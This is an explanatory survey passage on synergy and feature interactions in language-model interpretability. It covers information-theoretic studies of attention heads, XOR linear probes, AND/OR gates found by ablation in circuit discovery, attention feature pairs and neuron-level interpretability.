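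*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) shows how much a layer's position matters, though it does not measure synergy. It tested what happens when Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, skips or repeats blocks of layers without retraining. Accuracy collapsed when a block included layers from both before and after layer 6. Skipping layers past layer 25 made little difference. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions.

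If the model can easily do without its late layers, noise in late heads should do little harm regardless of their synergy. But a head's position may not explain everything, because the redundant periphery also includes early layers, and the model is sensitive to changes around layer 6.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the same pairwise decomposition to Qwen3-8B as it solved school mathematics problems, and also found the most synergistic heads in the middle layers. In Gemma3-12B, accuracy fell most when they removed the most synergistic heads, less when they removed random heads, and least when they removed the most redundant heads. When they measured only the MLP blocks, the other main component of each layer, synergy rose gradually towards the later middle layers instead of forming a distinct central region.

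Zhang and colleagues also found evidence about the middle layers that does not depend on a synergy score. They gave the model word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. A classifier trained to recognise the rule in one vocabulary worked best on the other when it used what the middle layers added. This suggests that middle layers represent abstract rules. If so, damaging them should impair reasoning whether or not the synergy score is informative.

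A layer's position in the network may also help explain the fine-tuning result. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the gains from reinforcement learning in models that process images and text depend on the middle-to-late layers. Freezing the late layers during training eliminated the gains. These layers overlap only partly with the synergistic core, so the finding doesn't confirm the synergy explanation or replace it.

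A direct test would compare the most and least synergistic heads within the same layer. ProxySPEX's pruning experiment comes closer because it chose heads from groups of three neighbouring layers, but it measured functional interactions rather than information.

### Negative three-way terms

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, May 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It treats heads as players in a cooperative game and calculates Möbius terms from the joint entropy of their outputs. Each head's output was the sequence of positions it attended to most. The models were GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama, and the inputs were 500 school mathematics problems.

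With the sign convention in the paper's derivation, the term for two heads is their mutual information. The term for three heads is

I(X₁;X₂|X₃) − I(X₁;X₂),

which is the net synergy of any two heads about the third. Every three-way term was negative. For example, the value for the first three heads in GPT-2's first layer was −5.403. Bouchaffra concludes that groups of three heads are redundant.

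This does not contradict the synergistic core, because the two studies use "synergy" for different quantities. The 2022 study of neurons differs from both.

| Study | Activity of each part | Group | Target | Meaning of "synergy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauw and colleagues | A neuron's value for each image | Neurons in one layer, with the label | None singled out | Negative O-information |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Length of a head's output at each token | Two heads anywhere in the model | The same two heads at the next token | One part of a decomposition |
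| Bouchaffra | Positions that receive most attention | Three heads in one layer | None singled out | Positive net synergy |

Synergy can be present even when net synergy is negative. The three-way example also comes from GPT-2's first layer, where the synergistic-core account predicts redundancy as well.

The negative values may result from the small sample. Nearly every pair of heads in BERT's first layer had a mutual information of 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500, which is the largest value that 500 examples can give. This happens when each head produces a different sequence for every example. Each head's output then appears to determine every other head's output, even if the heads are independent, and any three of them get a term of −6.215.

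The GPT-2 figure fits the same explanation. One of the three heads had lower entropy than the others. If the other two produced a different sequence for every example, the three-way term would equal minus the entropy of the low-entropy head, and that head's mutual information with each of the others would equal its entropy. The lowest pairwise mutual information values were about 5.4, which matches the three-way term of −5.403. Shuffling each head's outputs separately across examples would show how much of the apparent redundancy is real.

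Bouchaffra also used the one-head and two-head terms to decide which heads to remove. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads from GPT-2 raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing random heads raised it to about 38. When less than about 12% of heads were removed, random removal was sometimes better. The score leaves out the three-way terms, so the pruning results do not test them. The score also ranks a head higher for sharing information with other heads, whereas Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that the heads with the most redundancy mattered least.

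### Steps of reasoning

Partial information decomposition can also describe the text a model writes while working on a problem. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, October 2026) splits the information about a final answer between the current reasoning step and all the steps before it. The features here are pieces of text rather than parts of a network.

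One written solution is not enough to estimate probabilities, so the researchers had another language model produce up to 50 versions of each problem and its solution, with different numbers but the same steps. A small text model converted the earlier steps, the current step and the answer into vectors, and the researchers grouped the vectors for each of these three into ten clusters. They then estimated the four parts using the BROJA definition.

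In a simple test, the first step calculated 3x, the second calculated 2y, and the answer was 3x + 2y. Most of the information in these two steps was synergistic, and the synergy fell as Halder and colleagues introduced more errors into either step. When a later step repeated an earlier calculation, redundancy dominated. They used this pattern to build an index of repetition, defined as redundancy minus a multiple of either the current step's unique information or the synergy, whichever is larger. The index identified redundant steps in a labelled benchmark with 61.9% accuracy, compared with about 52% for text similarity and 48% for a measure based on information gain.

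The number of repetitive steps in a solution also correlated strongly with its length, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 on school mathematics problems. Part of this correlation may arise simply because longer solutions have more steps that could be repetitive. Models fine-tuned on less repetitive solutions wrote shorter solutions with similar accuracy, but their training solutions were probably shorter too.

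The bit values are less reliable than the comparisons between parts. In one problem, increasing the number of clusters from 10 to 20 raised the synergy between the fourth step and the earlier ones from 0.12 to 0.34 bits, although unique information in the fourth step remained the largest part. Even ten clusters per variable give 1,000 possible combinations, far more than 50 versions of a problem can cover.

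### Emergence and fragility

Riedl and Rosas argue that claims of *emergence*, the idea that a system can do something its parts do not account for, should require measured synergy. They say researchers use the word for too many different things, from circuits in a language model to teams of AI agents, without a common test. Under their criterion, a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about an outcome relevant to its task. They contrast this with calling an ability emergent because it appears suddenly as models grow. The suddenness can be an artefact of how researchers score the task.

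One of their tests applies to a large-scale property V of a system with parts X₁ to Xₙ. It asks whether V predicts its own future better than the parts do:

Ψ = I(Vₜ;Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ;Vₜ₊₁).

If the parts are random bits whose overall parity stays the same from one step to the next, no single bit predicts the parity, and Ψ is 1 bit. Ψ can subtract shared information more than once, as net synergy can with three or more features, so a negative Ψ does not rule out emergence.

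Riedl applied such tests to groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the group tried to make the sum match a hidden target, with only "too high" or "too low" as feedback. The groups showed synergy, but neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success. Groups did better when they had both, which Riedl and Rosas take to mean that agents need to share a goal and play different roles.

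They answer several objections. One is that simpler measures would be enough. They reply that researchers can keep using those measures but need the decomposition to explain what they capture. Another is that networks, teams of agents and people working with AI are too different for one theory. They accept that the mechanisms differ and say experiments must decide whether the comparison is more than an analogy.

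The criterion is also easy to meet. The number of heads in two coin tosses carries half a bit of net synergy, and few people would call it emergent. Synergy could still be necessary for emergence, but finding it is weak evidence of emergence if ordinary sums have it too. The result depends on how the researcher divides the system, since recoding the parts can create or remove synergy. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine the parts, the target, the timescale or the redundancy measure, and they ask researchers to justify these choices and try alternatives.

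They also claim that synergy is efficient but fragile. Two copies of a bit store only one bit of information, but the bit survives if either copy fails. If a bit is available only as the XOR of two others, losing either one destroys it. Riedl and Rosas see this fragility in the ablation results for the synergistic core. The same results would occur if highly ranked heads simply carried more information, a possibility that Proca and colleagues raised about their own ablations.

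Synergistic information can survive the loss of a part. Let s be a secret bit and r a number drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2, and let three parts hold r, r + s and r + 2s, each reduced to its remainder after division by 3. No part alone gives any information about s, but any two reveal it. The information is therefore synergistic in Griffith and Koch's sense, yet losing any one part leaves it intact. A score that covers only pairs cannot distinguish this arrangement from an ordinary XOR, because in both cases the pair gives the whole bit and neither member alone gives any of it.

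## Feature combinations found by probes and circuit analysis

Much interpretability research looks for single directions or components inside a network that have a recognisable meaning. Two of its standard tools are probes, which test whether a property can be read from a network's activations, and ablation. Feature combinations make the results of both harder to interpret.

### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a feature of the input from a network's internal activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts that the feature is present if the total is above a threshold. If the probe is accurate, researchers often say that the network *linearly represents* the feature.

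Suppose a network represents two yes–no features, a and b, along separate directions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probe then computes

score = w₁a + w₂b + c

and answers yes if the score is positive. AND and OR come for free. The score a + b − 1.5 is positive only if both features are present, and a + b − 0.5 is positive if at least one is. But no choice of weights gives XOR. The score would have to be positive at (0,1) and (1,0) and negative at (0,0) and (1,1), yet the two scores in each pair add up to the same number, w₁ + w₂ + 2c.

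An OR probe gives the right answer for XOR in three of the four cases, so it scores 75% if the cases are equally common. Only a higher score shows that the network has combined the features. For a linear probe to read XOR, the network must represent a nonlinear function of a and b along a third direction. The product ab is enough, because XOR equals a + b − 2ab, and it also lets a linear probe read every other Boolean function of a and b.

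A linear probe can reliably detect even AND from two separately represented features only if their activations cluster tightly around the four combinations of present and absent. Suppose instead that the two activations vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and each feature counts as present when its activation is above ½. A probe that adds the two activations and applies a threshold is then right about AND at most 92% of the time.

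### XORs of arbitrary features

Rohin Shah suggested that language models often represent XORs of features even when the XORs have no obvious use. Marks (2024) tried to disprove this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* but concluded that Shah was right.

The main experiment used LLaMA-2-13B and 3,000 statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", half of them negated. Marks put "Alice:" before half of the statements and "Bob:" before the rest. This gave three features: whether the speaker is Alice, whether the statement contains "not", and whether it is true. The probes read the model's activations at the final full stop, after layer 14. The probes were trained on 80% of the statements and tested on the other 20%.

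The XOR of "Alice" and "not" is true of Alice's plain statements and Bob's negated ones. This category has no apparent use, but a probe could identify it almost perfectly. Marks also tried putting the names at the end, and adding "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed" to random text. In every case, some probe classified the XOR perfectly or almost perfectly.

The evidence comes from the held-out statements. Training accuracy would have meant little, because a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of 2,400 examples when the activations have 5,120 dimensions.

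As a control, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's matrices, which erases what the model has learned but keeps the distribution of weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", since the same word always enters the network as the same vector. But the XOR probe's accuracy was no better than 75%. So the model's training, and not just its architecture, made the XOR readable.

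Such controls matter because many interpretability methods find patterns in untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists probing among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialized networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

### Corrections and a failed replication

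Some of the control probes scored well below 50%, which should not happen on a yes–no question with a large test set. Commenters on the post traced this to how the data were split. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false, and eight are chosen at random for training. If more of the eight are true, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that learns the more common answer in training will be right only 28% of the time on average. Marks accepted the explanation and reran the probes on 10,000 inputs to check that a larger dataset avoids the problem.

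The error lowers test scores, so it does not explain the high XOR scores. A replication attempt on a different model raises more doubt. A commenter put "Alice" or "Bob" before each of 100,000 Amazon reviews. Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment each scored above 90%, but the XOR probe's score varied by layer and never exceeded 75%.

That is about what an OR probe would score. If sentiment can be read from a model only 90% of the time, an OR probe would score about 70%, so the result is consistent with a weak XOR signal but not a strong one. The commenter described the result as low-confidence. Another attempt, on the much smaller Pythia-70m, produced a score above 75% only in the last layer at one stage of training. Whether XORs are readable therefore depends on the model and the features, and the near-perfect scores may not be typical.

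### Why a network might represent XORs

One explanation is that random nonlinear layers produce XOR directions by accident. The shuffled-weights control counts against this, but a commenter's small experiment suggests it can happen. XOR became readable in ten random layers with skip connections, but only when the input repeated each feature many times. Trained language models store features redundantly, though perhaps not to that extent.

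A second explanation is interference between features. Suppose a network writes feature a along a direction v when b is absent, and along a slightly different direction, v + d, when b is present. The activations then contain

a·v + ab·d,

and the second term is the product that a probe needs to read XOR. This could happen when two features rely on the same attention heads, because a head that is busy retrieving one feature contributes less to the other.

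Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study a related effect in a one-layer transformer. Features share a limited number of dimensions, so weights can connect unrelated features. These connections are linear, so they cannot create an XOR by themselves.

XOR may also be readable because the network has many other features that each correlate slightly with some combination of a and b. For example, it is useful for a model to represent "Michael Jordan" separately from "Michael" and "Jordan", and the resulting feature acts as the product of the features for the two names. Marks gave this explanation the most weight, but noted that near-perfect accuracy on arbitrary pairs would require either many such features or a few with very little noise.

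Finally, the combinations may be useful. A network might compute many combinations in its early layers in case later layers can use them, then discard most of them. Some XORs are clearly useful, since the word "not" reverses whether a statement is true. If usefulness is the reason, the arbitrary XORs should fade in models trained to be sparse, and deleting them should make a model worse at learning from examples in its prompt. If interference is the reason, XOR directions should instead be weak by-products. They were weak in LLaMA-2-13B, where "not" and "Alice" appeared in the first and third directions of greatest variation, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards.

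A network cannot give every combination of features its own strong direction. Even counting only pairs, 102 features have more combinations than LLaMA-2-13B's activations have dimensions. Marks counted a feature as represented whenever a probe could classify it, but a probe can succeed even if the model does not use the direction it finds.

### Probes trained while another feature is constant

XOR directions can make a probe fail on new data even when the features a and b are uncorrelated. If b is absent from all the training examples, a and a XOR b are always equal in those examples, so the training data provides no basis for choosing between them.

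Suppose a shifts the activations by +1 or −1 along one direction, and a XOR b does the same along another. A probe trained to detect a on data without b, and to separate the classes as widely as possible, gives both directions equal weight. When b is present, the two shifts have opposite signs and cancel, so the probe does no better than chance. If a instead shifts the activations by +2 or −2, the probe's weights are 2 and 1. Its score for a positive example is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 in training and 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3 when b is present, so it still classifies the example correctly, but with a smaller margin.

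The results in LLaMA-2-13B varied by feature. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, but one trained on plain statements did worse on negated ones. Training data for a probe should therefore vary any feature that might change when the probe is used, including features that seem unrelated.

A similar concern applies when researchers add directions to a model's activations instead of reading them. A *steering vector* is a direction added in this way to change the model's behaviour. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained two vectors that each steer a model towards one task but, when added together, steer it towards an unrelated third task. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, the result shows that such strong interactions between directions are possible, but not how often they occur in normal use.

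### AND and OR gates under ablation

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections in a network that together carry out a task. Researchers usually search for circuits by ablating one connection at a time, which works well when the effects of the connections add up. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when the effects do not add up.

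The paper compares two kinds of ablation. *Noising* replaces one activation in a normal run with its value from a run on an altered prompt. *Denoising* restores one normal activation in the run on the altered prompt. The table shows how much the output of a component with two inputs changes, with a normal input counted as 1 and an altered one as 0. An ADDER sums its inputs. The paper does not include XOR among its gates.

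| Gate | Noising one input | Noising both | Denoising one input | Denoising both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With an AND gate, noising either input alone removes the whole output, so the two effects add up to 2 when the total effect is 1. With an OR gate, noising either input alone changes nothing, so a search that tries them one at a time could miss both. Denoising has the opposite problem and misses AND gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) repeats this analysis and uses it to separate the gates in circuits.

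AND and OR have the same net synergy, 0.19 bits for fair, independent inputs, because OR is AND with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged. Their ablation results differ because the ablations start from one particular state, in which both inputs are 1. Averaging the noising and denoising effects removes this difference, since for two inputs the average is the Shapley value, which is ½ for each input of either gate.

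Chen and colleagues built the gates in a toy transformer whose two attention heads each output 1. If x is the sum of the heads' outputs and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, ReLU(x − 1) computes AND and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) computes OR. They then tested three ways of searching for circuits by noising:

- *Greedy search* removes connections one after another and keeps each removal that does little harm. It removes the first OR input it tries, and then finds that the second has become essential.
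- *Learned masks* optimize which connections to keep. They also keep one OR input, and the starting values determine which.
- *Linear estimation* multiplies the slope of the output by the change in each input. At x = 2 the OR function is flat, so both inputs get zero.

A circuit with only one input to each OR gate can reproduce the model's behaviour, but it is incomplete because the model would still work without it. Running both noising and denoising ablations solves this problem. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDERs.

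The main tests used GPT-2 small. In one task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing one AND connection had a similar effect to removing two, removing one OR connection had little effect, and removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. For components with only two inputs, these patterns follow from how the connections were classified, so this part of the test checks consistency rather than providing independent evidence.

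Across three tasks, removing circuits found with both noising and denoising reduced performance more than removing circuits of the same size found with noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. Among 1,000-connection circuits found with learned masks, the average difference between two circuits for the same task fell by about 90 to 108 connections. But the combined circuits were not clearly better at reproducing the model's behaviour, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

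AND gates mostly took inputs from heads with different functions. For example, an *induction head*, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text, needed both a head that detects repeated words and one that tracks the previous word. OR gates mostly took inputs from heads with the same function, which could act as backups. ADDERs contributed most to the output.

These results don't show how common combinations are inside a network, because the counts depend on the search method. Greedy search found nearly equal numbers of the three types of connection, while learned masks found many more ADDERs. The classification can also mistake an XOR gate for an ADDER, because changing either input alone alters the output under both noising and denoising. Changing both inputs has no effect, so only ablating them together would reveal the mistake. Ablations of the synergistic core, which switched heads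 off cumulatively, avoid some of these problems but don't show which heads work together.

### Attention as interactions between feature pairs

Attention depends on combinations by design. At each token, a head computes a *query* vector, and it compares this with a *key* vector from each earlier token. The product of the two is the attention score, and a higher score makes the head copy more information from that token. If x and y are the activations at the two positions, the score is xᵀMy, where M is a matrix of learned weights. Writing x as a sum of features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and y as a sum of features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ, gives

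score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (fᵢᵀMgⱼ).

Every term in the attention score is the product of one query feature and one key feature. For features with values +1 and −1, multiplication is equivalent to XOR, as in the parity tasks. An attention head can therefore compute in one step a function that a linear probe cannot compute from the two features, and neither position alone determines the score.

Anthropic's earlier *attribution graphs*, which trace how features affect each other and the output, could show what information an attention head moved but not why it attended to a particular token. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, the method held attention patterns fixed so that the effects of features would add up. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) broke attention scores into contributions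 from pairs of features and added these to the graphs.

In an induction head that copies text, for example, the largest terms match a query feature for "the current token is X" with a key feature for "the token after X". A later example in the Transformer Circuits Thread is a looser kind of induction head that responds to poetry. For two lines ending in "dream" and "gleam", the important terms involved a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line.

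The number of terms is a practical difficulty, since one score has 10,000 of them when 100 features are active at each position. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead look for a few directions along which queries and keys align, and find some that correspond to categories of meaning. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns feature pairs into rules in which one feature followed later by another makes some output feature more or less likely.

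A list of feature pairs explains the attention score but doesn't fully explain how much attention each token receives. The attention on earlier tokens adds up to a fixed total, so the effect of one matching pair also depends on how well the other tokens match.

### Reading neurons one at a time

In late 2026, several studies argued that single neurons are easier to understand than many researchers had assumed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, looked at both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John" to the output.

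A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This makes it more reasonable to give each neuron a label. It doesn't show that neurons act independently, because it measures how many concepts one neuron adds, not how many neurons a result requires. For example, each input of an AND gate can have one clear meaning even though neither can turn the output on alone.

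Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. This could be because the neurons back each other up, as in an OR gate, or because each one contributes a little. Distinguishing these two explanations requires ablating neurons in groups.

A readable neuron can itself combine features. In many current models, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. A neuron that fires only when two features occur together represents their combination in a single variable. Synergy depends on the choice of variables, so information that is synergistic between the neuron's inputs may not be synergistic between neurons in the next layer.

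Other studies support reading neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons need no more components than circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split activations into simpler parts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single function or one that is far more important than the rest. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert modules raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%.

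The number of neurons needed for each token still grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose about twentyfold. Twenty times as many neurons form about 400 times as many pairs, so checking how neurons combine becomes harder even if each one has a clear label.

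### Synergistic variables in world models

The same problem arises for researchers who want to build interpretable models rather than analyse existing ones. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, a forum post from September 2025, discusses how to turn a large set of low-level variables into a short, well-organized description of the world. Its basic method is to remove redundancy by moving the information that several variables share into a separate, higher-level variable, leaving each original with only the information unique to it. For pictures of dogs, this would mean storing the general properties of dogs once and the details of each dog separately.

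Synergy doesn't fit this method because no single variable contains the information to be moved. The post therefore defines a *synergistic variable* for each group of variables, which carries as much information as possible about the whole group and none about any smaller part of it. For two independent fair bits, the synergistic variable is their XOR. The method then adds all the synergistic variables to the original ones and removes redundancy as before.

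This makes the description longer. Two independent bits contain 2 bits of information, but the bits and their XOR make three one-bit variables. Partial information decomposition avoids the problem because it only measures amounts of information, without constructing variables. The post tentatively suggests that synergistic variables describe the type of system rather than its current state, so the extra bit would not be double counting. That suggestion fits a law that holds in every observation, but not the XOR of two independent bits, which varies between observations.

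A commenter asked why the method needed synergy, suggesting that it could build the whole hierarchy from redundancy and ignore the cases that redundancy handles badly. The commenter said that a related framework called Condensation ignores such cases, and that they only make its results approximate. The post's author replied that synergy seemed too major a feature of reality to ignore.

How much is lost depends on what the model has to predict. If nothing else depends on the XOR of two bits, leaving it out loses nothing, because anyone who needs it can calculate it from the bits. But suppose a third recorded variable, Z, always equals that XOR. No two of the three variables share any information. However much data is available, a method that looks for redundancy between pairs would therefore store all three, using 3 bits per observation instead of 2, and a model that leaves out both Z and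 the rule could not predict Z better than chance.

The commenter also proposed a compromise in which the model records the synergy as a relationship (X and Y together cause Z) instead of an extra variable. This rule has a fixed length, so over a million observations it saves almost a million bits. The author called the compromise somewhat inelegant but workable.

Another suggestion was to look for redundancy between groups of variables as well as between single ones. No single atom shows that an animal is a dog, but the atoms of its head, its paw or a strand of its DNA may each be enough. "Dog" is then information that several groups share, like the term {12}{13} in the lattice of a partial information decomposition. The author said this definition felt more correct. It removes the need to search separately for synergistic variables, but the synergy remains within each group of atoms.
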